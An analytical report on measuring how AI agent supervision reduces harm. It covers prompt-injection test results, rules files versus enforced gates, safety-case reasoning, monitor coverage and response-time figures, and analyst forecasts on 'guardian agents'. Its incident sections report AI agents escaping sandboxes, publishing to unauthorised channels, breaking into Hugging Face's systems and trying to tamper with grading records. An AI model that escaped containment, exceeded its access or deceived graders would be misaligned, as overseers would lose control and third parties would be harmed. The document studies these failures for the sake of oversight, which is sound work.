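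| Model | Without the probe | With the probe | Reduction from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 3.4-fold |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 3.1-fold |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 3.4-fold |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 1.1-fold |

Adding the probe to Opus 4.8 cut successful attacks 3.4-fold, while switching to Opus 5 without the probe cut them 12.6-fold. Doing both cut them 39-fold. The probe was proportionally nearly as effective on Opus 5 as on Opus 4.8, since equal effectiveness would have given a 42-fold reduction. But it stopped only about 30 attacks per 8,000 on Opus 5, compared with about 395 on Opus 4.8. The probe made almost no difference with Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

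The gap between the probe and the upgrade is much smaller if the attacker needs to succeed only once. Against Opus 4.8 without the probe, at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios. The probe reduced this to 15, the upgrade to 13, and both together to 4. A company facing persistent attackers would gain nearly as much from the probe as from the upgrade, and much more from both.

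The comparison may make the newer model look more robust than it is. Gray Swan's attacker learned its methods on an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it on the latest ones, so those methods may work better against Opus 4.8 than against the newer model. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

Anthropic's earlier test of its Chrome extension gave the opposite ranking. Without safeguards, 13.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded. Moving to Opus 4.5 lowered this to 8.0%, while keeping Sonnet 4.5 and adding a new set of safeguards lowered it to 1.9%. The previous safeguards had lowered it only to 10.8%. Even for one company and one kind of attack, whether changing the agent or adding a supervisor reduces harm more depends on which model and which safeguards are compared.

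Results also depend on how the agent works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards. When it operated a computer through the screen, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Restricting the kind of work made more difference here than adding safeguards.

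Readers can easily credit the agent with what a supervisor achieved. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, mentions only the model, but the article explains that the result, no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, requires auto mode.

The probes also blur the distinction between changing the agent and supervising it, because they only warn the agent, which then has to act on the warning. Part of the harm reduction attributed to a probe therefore comes from the agent's own response to good warnings.

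### Written rules and an enforced gate

Many companies try to change an agent's behaviour by writing rules in a file that it reads before starting work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare such a file with a gate, a filter that blocks listed requests whatever the agent's reasons. The file changes the agent's instructions but not its training, and the gate is an environmental limit rather than a supervisor that judges actions. The experiment is still relevant because it was meant to vary the file and the gate separately.

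Dhuri, an independent researcher, deposited his hypotheses and analysis code in a research archive before the run. Four coding agents worked on small programs with either no file, a 278-word file of rules or a neutral file of about the same length. He turned off the agents' own permission prompts. Three of the agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, also met situations that tempted them across a boundary:

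- A service refuses a request, and the documentation mentions an old route marked "do not use".
- The agent's access token has expired, and a more powerful one lies in a file it doesn't need.
- Text in the project tells the agent to send its token to another address.
- A file recommends an invented software package for a job that needs none.

The gate covered the first three situations. Dhuri planned to test the neutral file there only without the gate, and the other two conditions both with and without it. Because of a mistake in his script, those two ran only with the gate:

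| File | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 45 runs included a forbidden request, all blocked | Not run |
| Rules | 2 of 45 runs included a forbidden request, all blocked | Not run |
| Neutral | Not planned | 7 of 45 runs included a forbidden request that reached the service |

The 7 runs without the gate can't be compared directly with the 5 behind it, because the files differed and the gate had also removed the planted instruction from six runs. No column contains both the neutral file and another file, and no row contains both gate conditions. In 3 of the 7 runs without the gate, the service itself refused the requests.

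Dhuri reports "no verdict" on whether the rules file changed behaviour at any of the boundaries, because he had decided in advance to give none with fewer than 20 runs per condition and had 15 for each boundary. This is the right decision, since 3 attempts and 2 attempts could easily come from the same underlying rate. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests it received, which mainly confirms that it worked as built. It would have let through any harmful request that Dhuri had not listed.

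The clearest pattern is a difference between agents. OpenCode made forbidden requests in 5 of its 30 runs behind the gate, while Claude Code and Codex made none in their combined 60 runs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their combined rate is about 5%. OpenCode also used the more powerful token in all five runs without a rules file. With the file, it tried only once, and the gate stopped it. Dhuri treats this as a lead for his next study, not a finding.

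The rules also lowered one agent's score. One rule required certain operations to be safe to repeat, and another required the agent to follow the task exactly. Codex applied the first rule to parts of the program not mentioned in the task, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

Dhuri cites two other experiments on the same question. In one, agents complied with a project's rules 67.0% of the time when the rules were only in the prompt, and 88.3% of the time when a system called ContextCov turned them into checks outside the model. This reduced violations by a factor of nearly three. In the other, IssueTrojanBench, 66.5% of malicious requests got past every safeguard, and nearly all the refusals came from the models rather than the software around them.

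### Limits tested for their cost

*Permission Denied* comes closest to a complete factorial design. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 agents on 89 tasks under three levels of restriction, three times each. The strictest level limited network access to a fixed list of sites, made most of the file system read-only and took away administrator privileges.

Every agent completed fewer tasks under the strictest level and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its costs rose by 167%, while Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its costs rose by 21%. Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something that the policy forbids. Agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. Instead, they kept working until time ran out or handed in a wrong solution. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections.

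Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions reduce agents' performance, but not how much harm they prevent. Counting harmful actions across the same grid of agents and restrictions would let a buyer compare the two. A restriction that lowers one agent's performance by 7 points and another's by 18 may be worthwhile only for the first, even if it prevents the same harm in both.

### What production sessions can't show

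Experiments use invented tasks, but there are also records of real use. In sessions that Anthropic had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not asked for was less common with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). "Serious" meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale, about as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The difference held at every level of severity.

However, users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions involving live systems and in 1% of all others, whichever mode the user picks. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto mode sessions involved live systems, the overall rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented no harm. A split like this is plausible because Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems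 themselves.

"Manual approval" also includes some sessions in which users were asked to approve little. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules permit almost anything. Auto mode does not apply the broadest rules, so some of its advantage may be over commands that went unchecked. People who adopted auto mode early may also have used newer models, in which case the comparison reflects a change of agent as well as a change of supervisor. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so other customers' experience may differ.

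Random assignment would deal with most of this. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it could have switched a random half of its users a month early and compared serious harms per 1,000 sessions in the two groups. If the groups used the same mix of models, the difference would be the supervisor's effect in real work, at real rates of harm.

### Threats without an experiment

Nearly all the evidence from tests that vary both the agent and the supervisor concerns prompt injection, and most of it comes from Anthropic. For overeager actions, such as deleting the wrong branches, researchers have varied only one at a time, so we can't yet tell which change reduces harm more. Ji and colleagues tested one agent with and without auto mode and found little difference in the number of tasks it completed safely. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is less destructive than Opus 4.7 but doesn't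 report a matching test of a supervisor.

Tests this size are too small to compare rates of rare harms. With about 90 runs per condition, a test can detect a drop from 19% to 6% four times out of five. Detecting a threefold drop from one harm in 10,000 runs would take about 235,000 runs per condition, or nearly a million for all four combinations. Rates in actual use can be similarly low. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. Comparing conditions at such low rates requires either records of real work with random assignment or artificial situations that make the harm more likely.

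An agent with aims of its own is a different problem. According to Anthropic, the attempts its monitoring caught were meant to complete the user's task, and it found no malicious actions or evasion of oversight. These findings therefore provide no rate of such behaviour that a better agent or a supervisor could reduce. They are reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would have detected the behaviour, and an agent hiding its aims would be the hardest to detect.

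Results on prompt injection may not carry over to an agent that pursues its own aims. In prompt injection tests, an outsider writes the attack in advance and the agent has no stake in its success, whereas an agent with its own aims could plan over many steps to evade a supervisor. Researchers can instruct a model to act as such an agent and try to cause harm, then measure how often a supervisor catches it. This does not measure how likely an agent is to attempt harm without being told to, which is what a safer design is supposed to reduce.

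## What must a safety argument based on supervision show?

A company with a supervised agent may have error rates from a test, a list of permissions and several months of records. It still has to decide whether this evidence shows that the agent is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the reasoning from the evidence to that decision, so that other people can look for weak points. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain, which formally introduced it for the nuclear industry in 1965. Aviation, carmaking and healthcare have since adopted it.

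### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the agent deletes an unrequested branch in fewer than 1 in 1,000 clean-up tasks". The evidence might be a log of 3,000 tasks without such a deletion. The argument is the reasoning that connects the log to the claim. That reasoning holds only if the log records every deletion, future tasks resemble the logged ones and nobody has changed the agent since. Each of these conditions is also a claim that needs its own evidence, so a safety case starts with one broad claim and divides it into supporting claims until it reaches statements that someone can check.

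People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI framework in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence. If the evidence were a set of hacking tasks that the model failed, a reader would still need reasons to think the tasks were hard enough and the model was trying.

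The top claim also needs a standard for acceptable risk. Under British safety law, risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The person responsible may accept the remaining risk once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a second reviewer for every payment would cost £200,000 a year and prevent £5,000 of expected losses. A company could reasonably do without one, but it should record the decision and who made it.

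Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that research on safety cases for advanced AI uses the term without enough of the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. They identify hazards, remove those they can and reduce the rest. In much of the AI work, researchers instead start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not because aircraft didn't crash during testing. A case written only at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made.

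The criticism is less fair to some of this work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper on the subject, covers decisions to develop a system as well as to release it, and counts design, training and fine-tuning as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the papers they criticise discuss the whole life of a system, but only briefly. Their criticism does apply to a buyer that puts a supervisor over somebody else's agent, because the buyer can say a good deal about the supervisor but very little about why the agent behaves as it does.

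Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection, which Feakins and colleagues discuss. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This reply works only if someone is responsible for looking for evidence against the case.

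### Six claims about a supervised agent

"Supervision keeps this agent's risk acceptable" is too broad to test. It depends on at least six narrower claims, shown here for an agent that maintains a company's shared code:

| Claim | What it requires for this agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the supervisor sees every action that could do serious harm | It checks edits to server settings as well as commands | A count of actions that skip review, and what they could affect |
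| Recognition: it recognises the harmful ones | It can tell a permitted deletion from a forbidden one | Error rates on closely matched cases that the developer hasn't seen |
| Timeliness: the response comes before the harm | A deletion waits for the verdict | Measured delays, including the time people take |
| Independence: it doesn't fail on the same occasions as the agent | It doesn't misread the same vague request | Its miss rate on harmful actions this agent really attempted |
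| Integrity: the agent can't alter it | The agent can't change its code, its rules or its records | A security review, and attempts by testers to change them |
| Continuity: the other five claims stay true as the agent changes | A new model or tool leads to new tests | A list of changes and the tests that followed each one |

The case also needs an estimate of how often the agent attempts harm.

### Where 29 harmful actions get through

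Coverage, recognition and timeliness can be combined into one number. Suppose the supervisor sees 90% of an agent's harmful actions, recognises 83% of those it sees and responds in time to 95% of those it recognises. The 83% matches the miss rate of 17% that Anthropic reported for real overeager actions, and the other two figures are invented. Of 100 harmful actions:

- 10 are never seen.
- 15.3 of the remaining 90 are seen but not recognised.
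- 3.7 of the remaining 74.7 are recognised too late.
- 71 are stopped, because 0.90 × 0.83 × 0.95 is about 0.71.

The company can multiply the three rates even if they are related, as long as it measures each one only on the actions left after the previous step. It can't use a recognition rate measured on easy commands, for example, if the supervisor mostly sees difficult ones.

The next table shows what the company would gain by improving one rate and leaving the others alone:

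| Rate improved | Share stopped if the company halves the shortfall | Share stopped if the rate reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (90%) | 74.9% | 78.9% |
| Recognition (83%) | 78.2% | 85.5% |
| Timeliness (95%) | 72.8% | 74.7% |

Improving recognition would help most, because it is the lowest of the three. Each percentage point gained in recognition stops 0.86 more harmful actions in 100, compared with 0.79 for coverage and 0.75 for timeliness, and recognition has the most room to improve. But coverage may be much easier to improve. A change of settings can be enough to send another kind of action to an existing supervisor, whereas Anthropic saw no overall gain from rewording its classifier's instructions.

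Improving one rate may not be enough. If the agent attempts 10 harmful actions in every 10,000 and the company will accept one, the supervisor has to stop 90% of the harmful actions. With perfect recognition alone, it would stop only 85.5%. With rates of 98%, 95% and 97%, it would stop 90.3%, just enough to meet the target.

The calculation counts all harmful actions equally, so it can overstate how much damage supervision prevents. If each of the 10 unseen actions does ten times as much damage as each of the others, stopping 71 actions prevents only 37% of the damage. Coverage would then be the first thing to improve.

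Independence, integrity and continuity don't appear as separate factors, but they determine whether the other numbers can be trusted. If the supervisor tends to misread the same requests as the agent, it might recognise only half of the agent's real mistakes, and the share stopped would fall to 43%. If someone disables the supervisor for one week a year, the average share stopped hardly changes, but an attacker who waits for that week faces no supervision. The 83% is itself uncertain. Anthropic's small test is compatible with miss rates of roughly 9% to 30%, which give a share stopped of 60% to 78%, even assuming the other two rates are correct.

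### A model that outlasted its tests

Several incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how these claims can fail. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that no pre-deployment test had revealed. In one case, the model got around its sandbox restrictions and published its results on GitHub, although its instructions were to post them only on Slack.

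Earlier models had given up when they met such limits, but the new one kept trying for about an hour. Years of accurate evidence that agents stop at the edge of a sandbox would have been misleading about this agent, which is a failure of continuity. The incident also shows why timeliness matters. OpenAI soon withdrew the results from GitHub, but several people had already read them and used the method in their own work.

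OpenAI also found that supervision could miss an outcome nobody would have approved when each step the model took towards it looked acceptable. It paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session and alert the user. It also changed the agent by training it to remember its instructions, which it had been losing track of during long tasks. This training kept it within bounds for longer.

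To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no numbers, and it judged all the missed ones to be low severity. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the reruns weren't an exact comparison.

The judgement of severity is also questionable. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out. A safety case should grade such an action by what it was likely to do, since the next one may not time out. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about rare failures.

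### An alert two weeks before the attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox during a test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already used monitors to read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

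OpenAI deliberately ran this test without safeguards that its customers' agents have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Average coverage across the company may therefore have been high even though coverage of one of the most dangerous activities was zero. A safety case for OpenAI's products could have been correct, but it would not have applied to this test, which was a different setting.

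Other alarms did work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised channel to communicate, and saw disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert led staff to a serious breach of an internal service, which they took offline |
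| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A new alert led to a wider investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

A safety case that reported only the detector's accuracy would have missed two problems with OpenAI's supervision of its agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate, which is true of the days of the attack itself. The first problem arose earlier, in June, when the monitoring found suspicious activity and people correctly identified its source but let the test continue. A better detector would not have changed that decision. The second was that the leaders who handled the July breach didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although another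 team had seen signs of it in May.

OpenAI doesn't explain why staff thought the test could continue. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, criticises the technical report for containing almost none of the agents' reasoning and none of the staff's. OpenAI's shorter account does quote some of the agents' reasoning, but the staff's reasoning matters more for judging a future safety case. Without it, it is hard to tell whether a similar alert would now lead to a different decision.

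After the attack, OpenAI ran its newer safeguards on records of it. OpenAI says its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. These results make it likely that coverage was the main gap. They are weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch the next attack, since OpenAI studied this incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour.

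OpenAI also compared the agent with and without the instructions and software that its customers' agents have. Adding these could reduce the agent's tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. This result is preliminary too, but it suggests that changing an agent's working conditions could have prevented most attempts before any supervisor had to recognise them.

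According to the report, the agents sometimes tried to tamper with their own records to deceive the software that graded them, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is some evidence of the log integrity that a safety case would need to show, though it can cover only the attempts that somebody noticed.

### From the first sign to the shutdown

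In August, OpenAI announced new rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The rules require monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and of any tool use by Astra models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something concerning. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

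The second time limit addresses what went wrong in June by requiring staff to have a reason to let a test continue, where previously they needed a reason to stop it. This will cause more interruptions, because some harmless runs will stop when nobody can clear them within half an hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards.

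In October, OpenAI described a monitoring system with several layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that reviewer models check training runs and internal coding work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press report from November, adds that a central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This control is part of the system that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a shutdown into each experiment.

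If each step takes as long as the targets allow, the total delay looks like this:

| Step | Longest delay under the target |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next check | 30 minutes |
| Issue the alert | 30 minutes |
| Decide whether it is a false alarm | 30 minutes |
| Stop the model | 35 seconds |

That is about an hour and a half. Most responses should be faster, but a safety case has to cover the slow ones. Whether an hour and a half is enough depends on the harm. The long-running model needed about an hour to get past its sandbox, so a response this slow could have come too late. The July attack left more time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed that attack, the new system alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached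 Hugging Face.

The October system provides some evidence of what it misses. For much of the activity it covers, a fast first layer decides what needs a closer look, and OpenAI also reviews a random 5% of what that layer clears. If reviewers found 5 harmful cases in that sample, the best estimate would be that the first layer had cleared about 100 in total, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 230. This estimate would omit harm that deceives every layer, because reviewers can count only the cases they recognise. Training runs and internal coding work skip the first layer and go straight to the reviewer models.

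### The September pause

The new arrangements had a real test on 20 September, when a model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Business Today, and a person began examining the alert three minutes later, while the training was still running. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate them.

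This is a large improvement, and it came from a real event instead of a replay. But it is only one event, and if a supervisor catches the one harmful run that occurs, the 95% lower bound on the supervisor's detection rate is only 5%. The response was also too slow to stop the agent from using its access to query a public chatbot. A query takes seconds, so an alert several minutes later could only limit what the agent did next.

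OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. Its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a different model. A pause this long makes sense if the company had lost confidence in its network restrictions, because every run that relied on them would then have lost part of its safety argument. The pause also shows that a containment failure can stop work for days even when the monitor catches it quickly.

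### Three kinds of safeguard before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

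The documents have to cover alignment, containment and monitoring together. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and a Chinese report, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, give the main requirements:

- For alignment, developers repair training tasks that reward cheating. They track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which this blocks further training. The software that grades a model doesn't see its written reasoning, so training gives the model less incentive to hide its intentions there.
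- For containment, they secure the sandbox and the systems around it, and have advanced models search both for weaknesses. They store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- For monitoring, they build a system that catches a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

Requiring all three is sensible because each covers a different failure. Suppose a model tries to escape in 1 run in 1,000, containment fails in 1 in 50 of those runs, and monitoring misses 1 in 10 of the escapes. An unnoticed escape would then occur in 1 run in 500,000. But the containment rate must come from runs in which a model is trying to escape. If a determined model succeeds half the time, an unnoticed escape would occur in 1 run in 20,000. Ordinary training runs would provide almost no evidence of that success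 rate, because most models in them never try to escape.

The proposal also requires someone from another team to write a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. This partly answers Greenblatt's concern. The dissent report resembles a "risk case", a document setting out a system's dangers. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of suggestions that developers review risk cases alongside safety cases, because authorities such as the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them, and because the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason to check how well dissent reports work, but not a strong reason to do without them, since a company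 under pressure to release a model needs someone with permission to argue against releasing it.

All these reviewers work for the company and read the same documents, so they may well make the same errors. OpenAI proposes to open the cases to its internal oversight bodies, such as the board's safety committee, and to give auditors enough access to check whether the arguments hold. It also proposes to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

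The proposal partly addresses York's main criticism. It moves the safety argument back into training, where developers can still change the model. They must also be ready to pause every affected run if a new weakness invalidates the case. But the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, leaving out earlier training and later use. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case by stage because an early decision can cause a hazard that appears much later. The long-running model, for example, learned its persistence in training and caused problems in use.

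The requirement to catch known kinds of misbehaviour has a similar gap, because the long-running model's failures were new. The published requirements also don't set a minimum detection rate for the monitor or a maximum acceptable risk, so two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

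### When the agent outgrows the argument

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends the approach beyond training, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI now trains advanced models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

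During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it can't yet depend on the model's alignment. As the model gets access to real systems, alignment and controls built into the product matter more. This shift is hard to avoid, but it means that the safety argument depends more on the model's disposition as the model becomes able to do more harm, and disposition is harder to verify than a network boundary. A safety case therefore most needs new evidence when access widens, and a good record from the sandbox can't supply all of it.

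Supervision can also become less accurate as models become more capable. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability level. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, the criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow.

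In the earlier calculation, a fall in recognition from 83% to 70% would reduce the share of harmful actions stopped from 71% to 60%. If the new agent attempted 10 harmful actions in 10,000, as the old one did, 4 would get through instead of 2.9. If it attempted only 5, about 2 would get through, and the company would be better off even with a less effective supervisor.

Proof at each level of capability also requires an agreed way to measure capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it computed them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce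 the levels. A regulator that adopted it in this form would have to rely on the developer's own figures to know when a new safety case was due.

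## How should analyst reports and vendor claims be judged?

A company buying a supervisory layer is more likely to have an analyst firm's market report and the vendors' descriptions of their own products than a safety case, which rarely comes with the purchase. Much of the vocabulary in these documents comes from Gartner, which coined the term "guardian agent".

### What Gartner counts as a guardian agent

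Gartner (2025) described guardian agents as AI-based technologies that support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI, and gave them three roles. For an agent that answers customers' emails and issues refunds, the roles would look like this:

- A reviewer checks the agent's output, such as a draft reply, for accuracy and acceptable use.
- A monitor tracks the refunds so that a person or another AI system can follow up.
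- A protector changes or blocks the agent's actions and permissions while it works, so it could stop a refund before the money left.

Of the three kinds of guardian agent, only the protector can stop a mistaken refund. A buyer therefore can't tell from the category alone whether a product can block anything.

On 25 February 2026, Gartner published its first *Market Guide for Guardian Agents*, which is stricter. The security vendor Orchid Security described the guide in an article it contributed to The Hacker News. The guide sets mandatory features in three areas, and an anonymous online summary, ai-era.pages.dev's *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, lists some of them:

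| Required area | Examples of features | What a buyer would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility and traceability | A catalogue of agents and their owners, and an audit trail that reveals tampering | What share of the company's agents and actions the product sees |
| Continuous assurance and evaluation | Ongoing checks on security, compliance and operational health | What an agent has to do to fail a check |
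| Runtime inspection and enforcement | Comparing an agent's actions with its goals, and detecting unusual behaviour | How many harmful actions get through, and how many harmless ones the product blocks |

These are functions, not levels of performance. A product that inspects every action but misses most of the harmful ones still has runtime inspection. "Continuous assurance" here means repeated checking, which justifies confidence only if the checks are good at finding problems.

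### When agents work across platforms

Gartner's best argument is that a platform's own safeguards don't extend beyond it. Suppose a sales agent on one company's platform asks an agent on another company's platform to email a customer list to a partner. The first platform records a request for help, and the second records an email its agent was told to send. Both may lack the information to detect that the list was confidential and the partner had no right to it. Gartner concludes in its guide that companies need a neutral layer across all their platforms, which it calls "the missing universal enforcement mechanism".

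The gap is real, but the argument doesn't show that any existing product fills it. Orchid points out that a gateway can check traffic between agents and tools only if that traffic goes through it. A module built into one platform can act faster but covers only that platform. Products that collect logs from everywhere often observe more than they intervene. The guide also says that platforms lack standard interfaces and describes current deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots".

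A neutral vendor may also know less than the platform's owner, which may be able to see an agent's reasoning. A company could reasonably use both, with the platform's supervisor judging individual actions and an outside product tracking what passes between platforms. According to Cato Networks, which sells network security, the guide recommends that buyers prioritise products independent of agent platforms. That is sensible advice about ownership, but a supervisor from an independent company can still make the same errors as the agent.

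### Four kinds of statement in one report

An analyst's report mixes statements that need different kinds of evidence:

| Kind of statement | Example from Gartner | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Guardian agents supervise AI agents | Does it make clear which products are included? |
| Survey figure | 28% of 147 IT leaders had deployed AI agents by May 2025 | Who answered, and what was the question? |
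| Recommendation | Match the controls to the agent's autonomy | Is the reasoning sound, and what are the alternatives? |
| Forecast | Guardian agents will take 5–7% of agentic AI budgets by 2028 | What is the percentage a share of, and how did the analyst arrive at it? |

The survey figure comes from a poll during a Gartner webinar. Of the 147 people who answered, 24% had deployed fewer than a dozen agents and another 4% had deployed more. The respondents had chosen to attend the webinar, and people interested in agents may have been more likely to do so. Even a random sample of 147 IT leaders would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

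Orchid's article cites a different survey from 2025, by the investment firm Team8, in which nearly 70% of enterprises already ran agents in production. That is well over double Gartner's figure. The surveys had different respondents, and the article defines an agent as "any system that can answer and act", which could include simple software. Both figures could be accurate, but neither measures how well anyone supervises the agents.

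Analysts' recommendations can be judged separately from their forecasts. In ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail*, Gartner predicts that governance failures will lead four in ten organisations to demote or decommission autonomous agents over the next year. It also recommends four levels of control, for agents that only read data, those that give advice, those that act after a person approves each action, and those that act alone. Even if the forecast is wrong, an agent that can only summarise documents needs fewer controls than one with access to the server, because it can't delete a branch.

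### What the forecasts measure

Gartner made the first forecast below in June 2025. IT Brew reports the second and third, and the vendor Polygraf AI quotes the last from the Market Guide.

| Forecast | By when | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian agents will account for "at least 10 to 15%" | 2030 | Agentic AI markets |
| They will take 5–7%, up from less than 1% in early 2026 | 2028 | Companies' budgets for agentic AI |
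| They will make about half of existing systems unnecessary at more than 70% of companies | 2029 | The risk and security systems that protect AI agents' activities |
| Internal violations of company policy, not malicious attacks, will cause at least 80% | Through 2028 | Unauthorised transactions by AI agents |

The first two forecasts don't form a growth curve, because a company's budget and the market are different totals. A budget may include staff and in-house software, which vendors' sales would leave out. "At least 10 to 15%" is also hard to check, because 11% is within the range but might not meet the minimum.

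The forecast for 2029 is that guardian agents will replace half of the systems that protect agents' activities at 70% of companies. If every company had the same number of these systems, that would be 35% of the total. The forecast doesn't cover other security software, but people could easily misquote it as a claim that guardian agents will replace half of all security software.

The last forecast is the most relevant to what a supervisor should be able to do. If it is right, a product tested only on prompt injection has been tested on the less common problem. But nobody can count the unauthorised transactions that go unnoticed, and attacks might cause more damage than the more common internal violations.

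None of these forecasts is evidence that guardian agents work. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on AI agents and raises the share spent on guardian agents from 1% to 6%. Its spending on guardian agents rises from $100,000 to $600,000 whether they miss 10% or 80% of harmful actions. Poor performance could also increase spending if it led customers to buy a second product.

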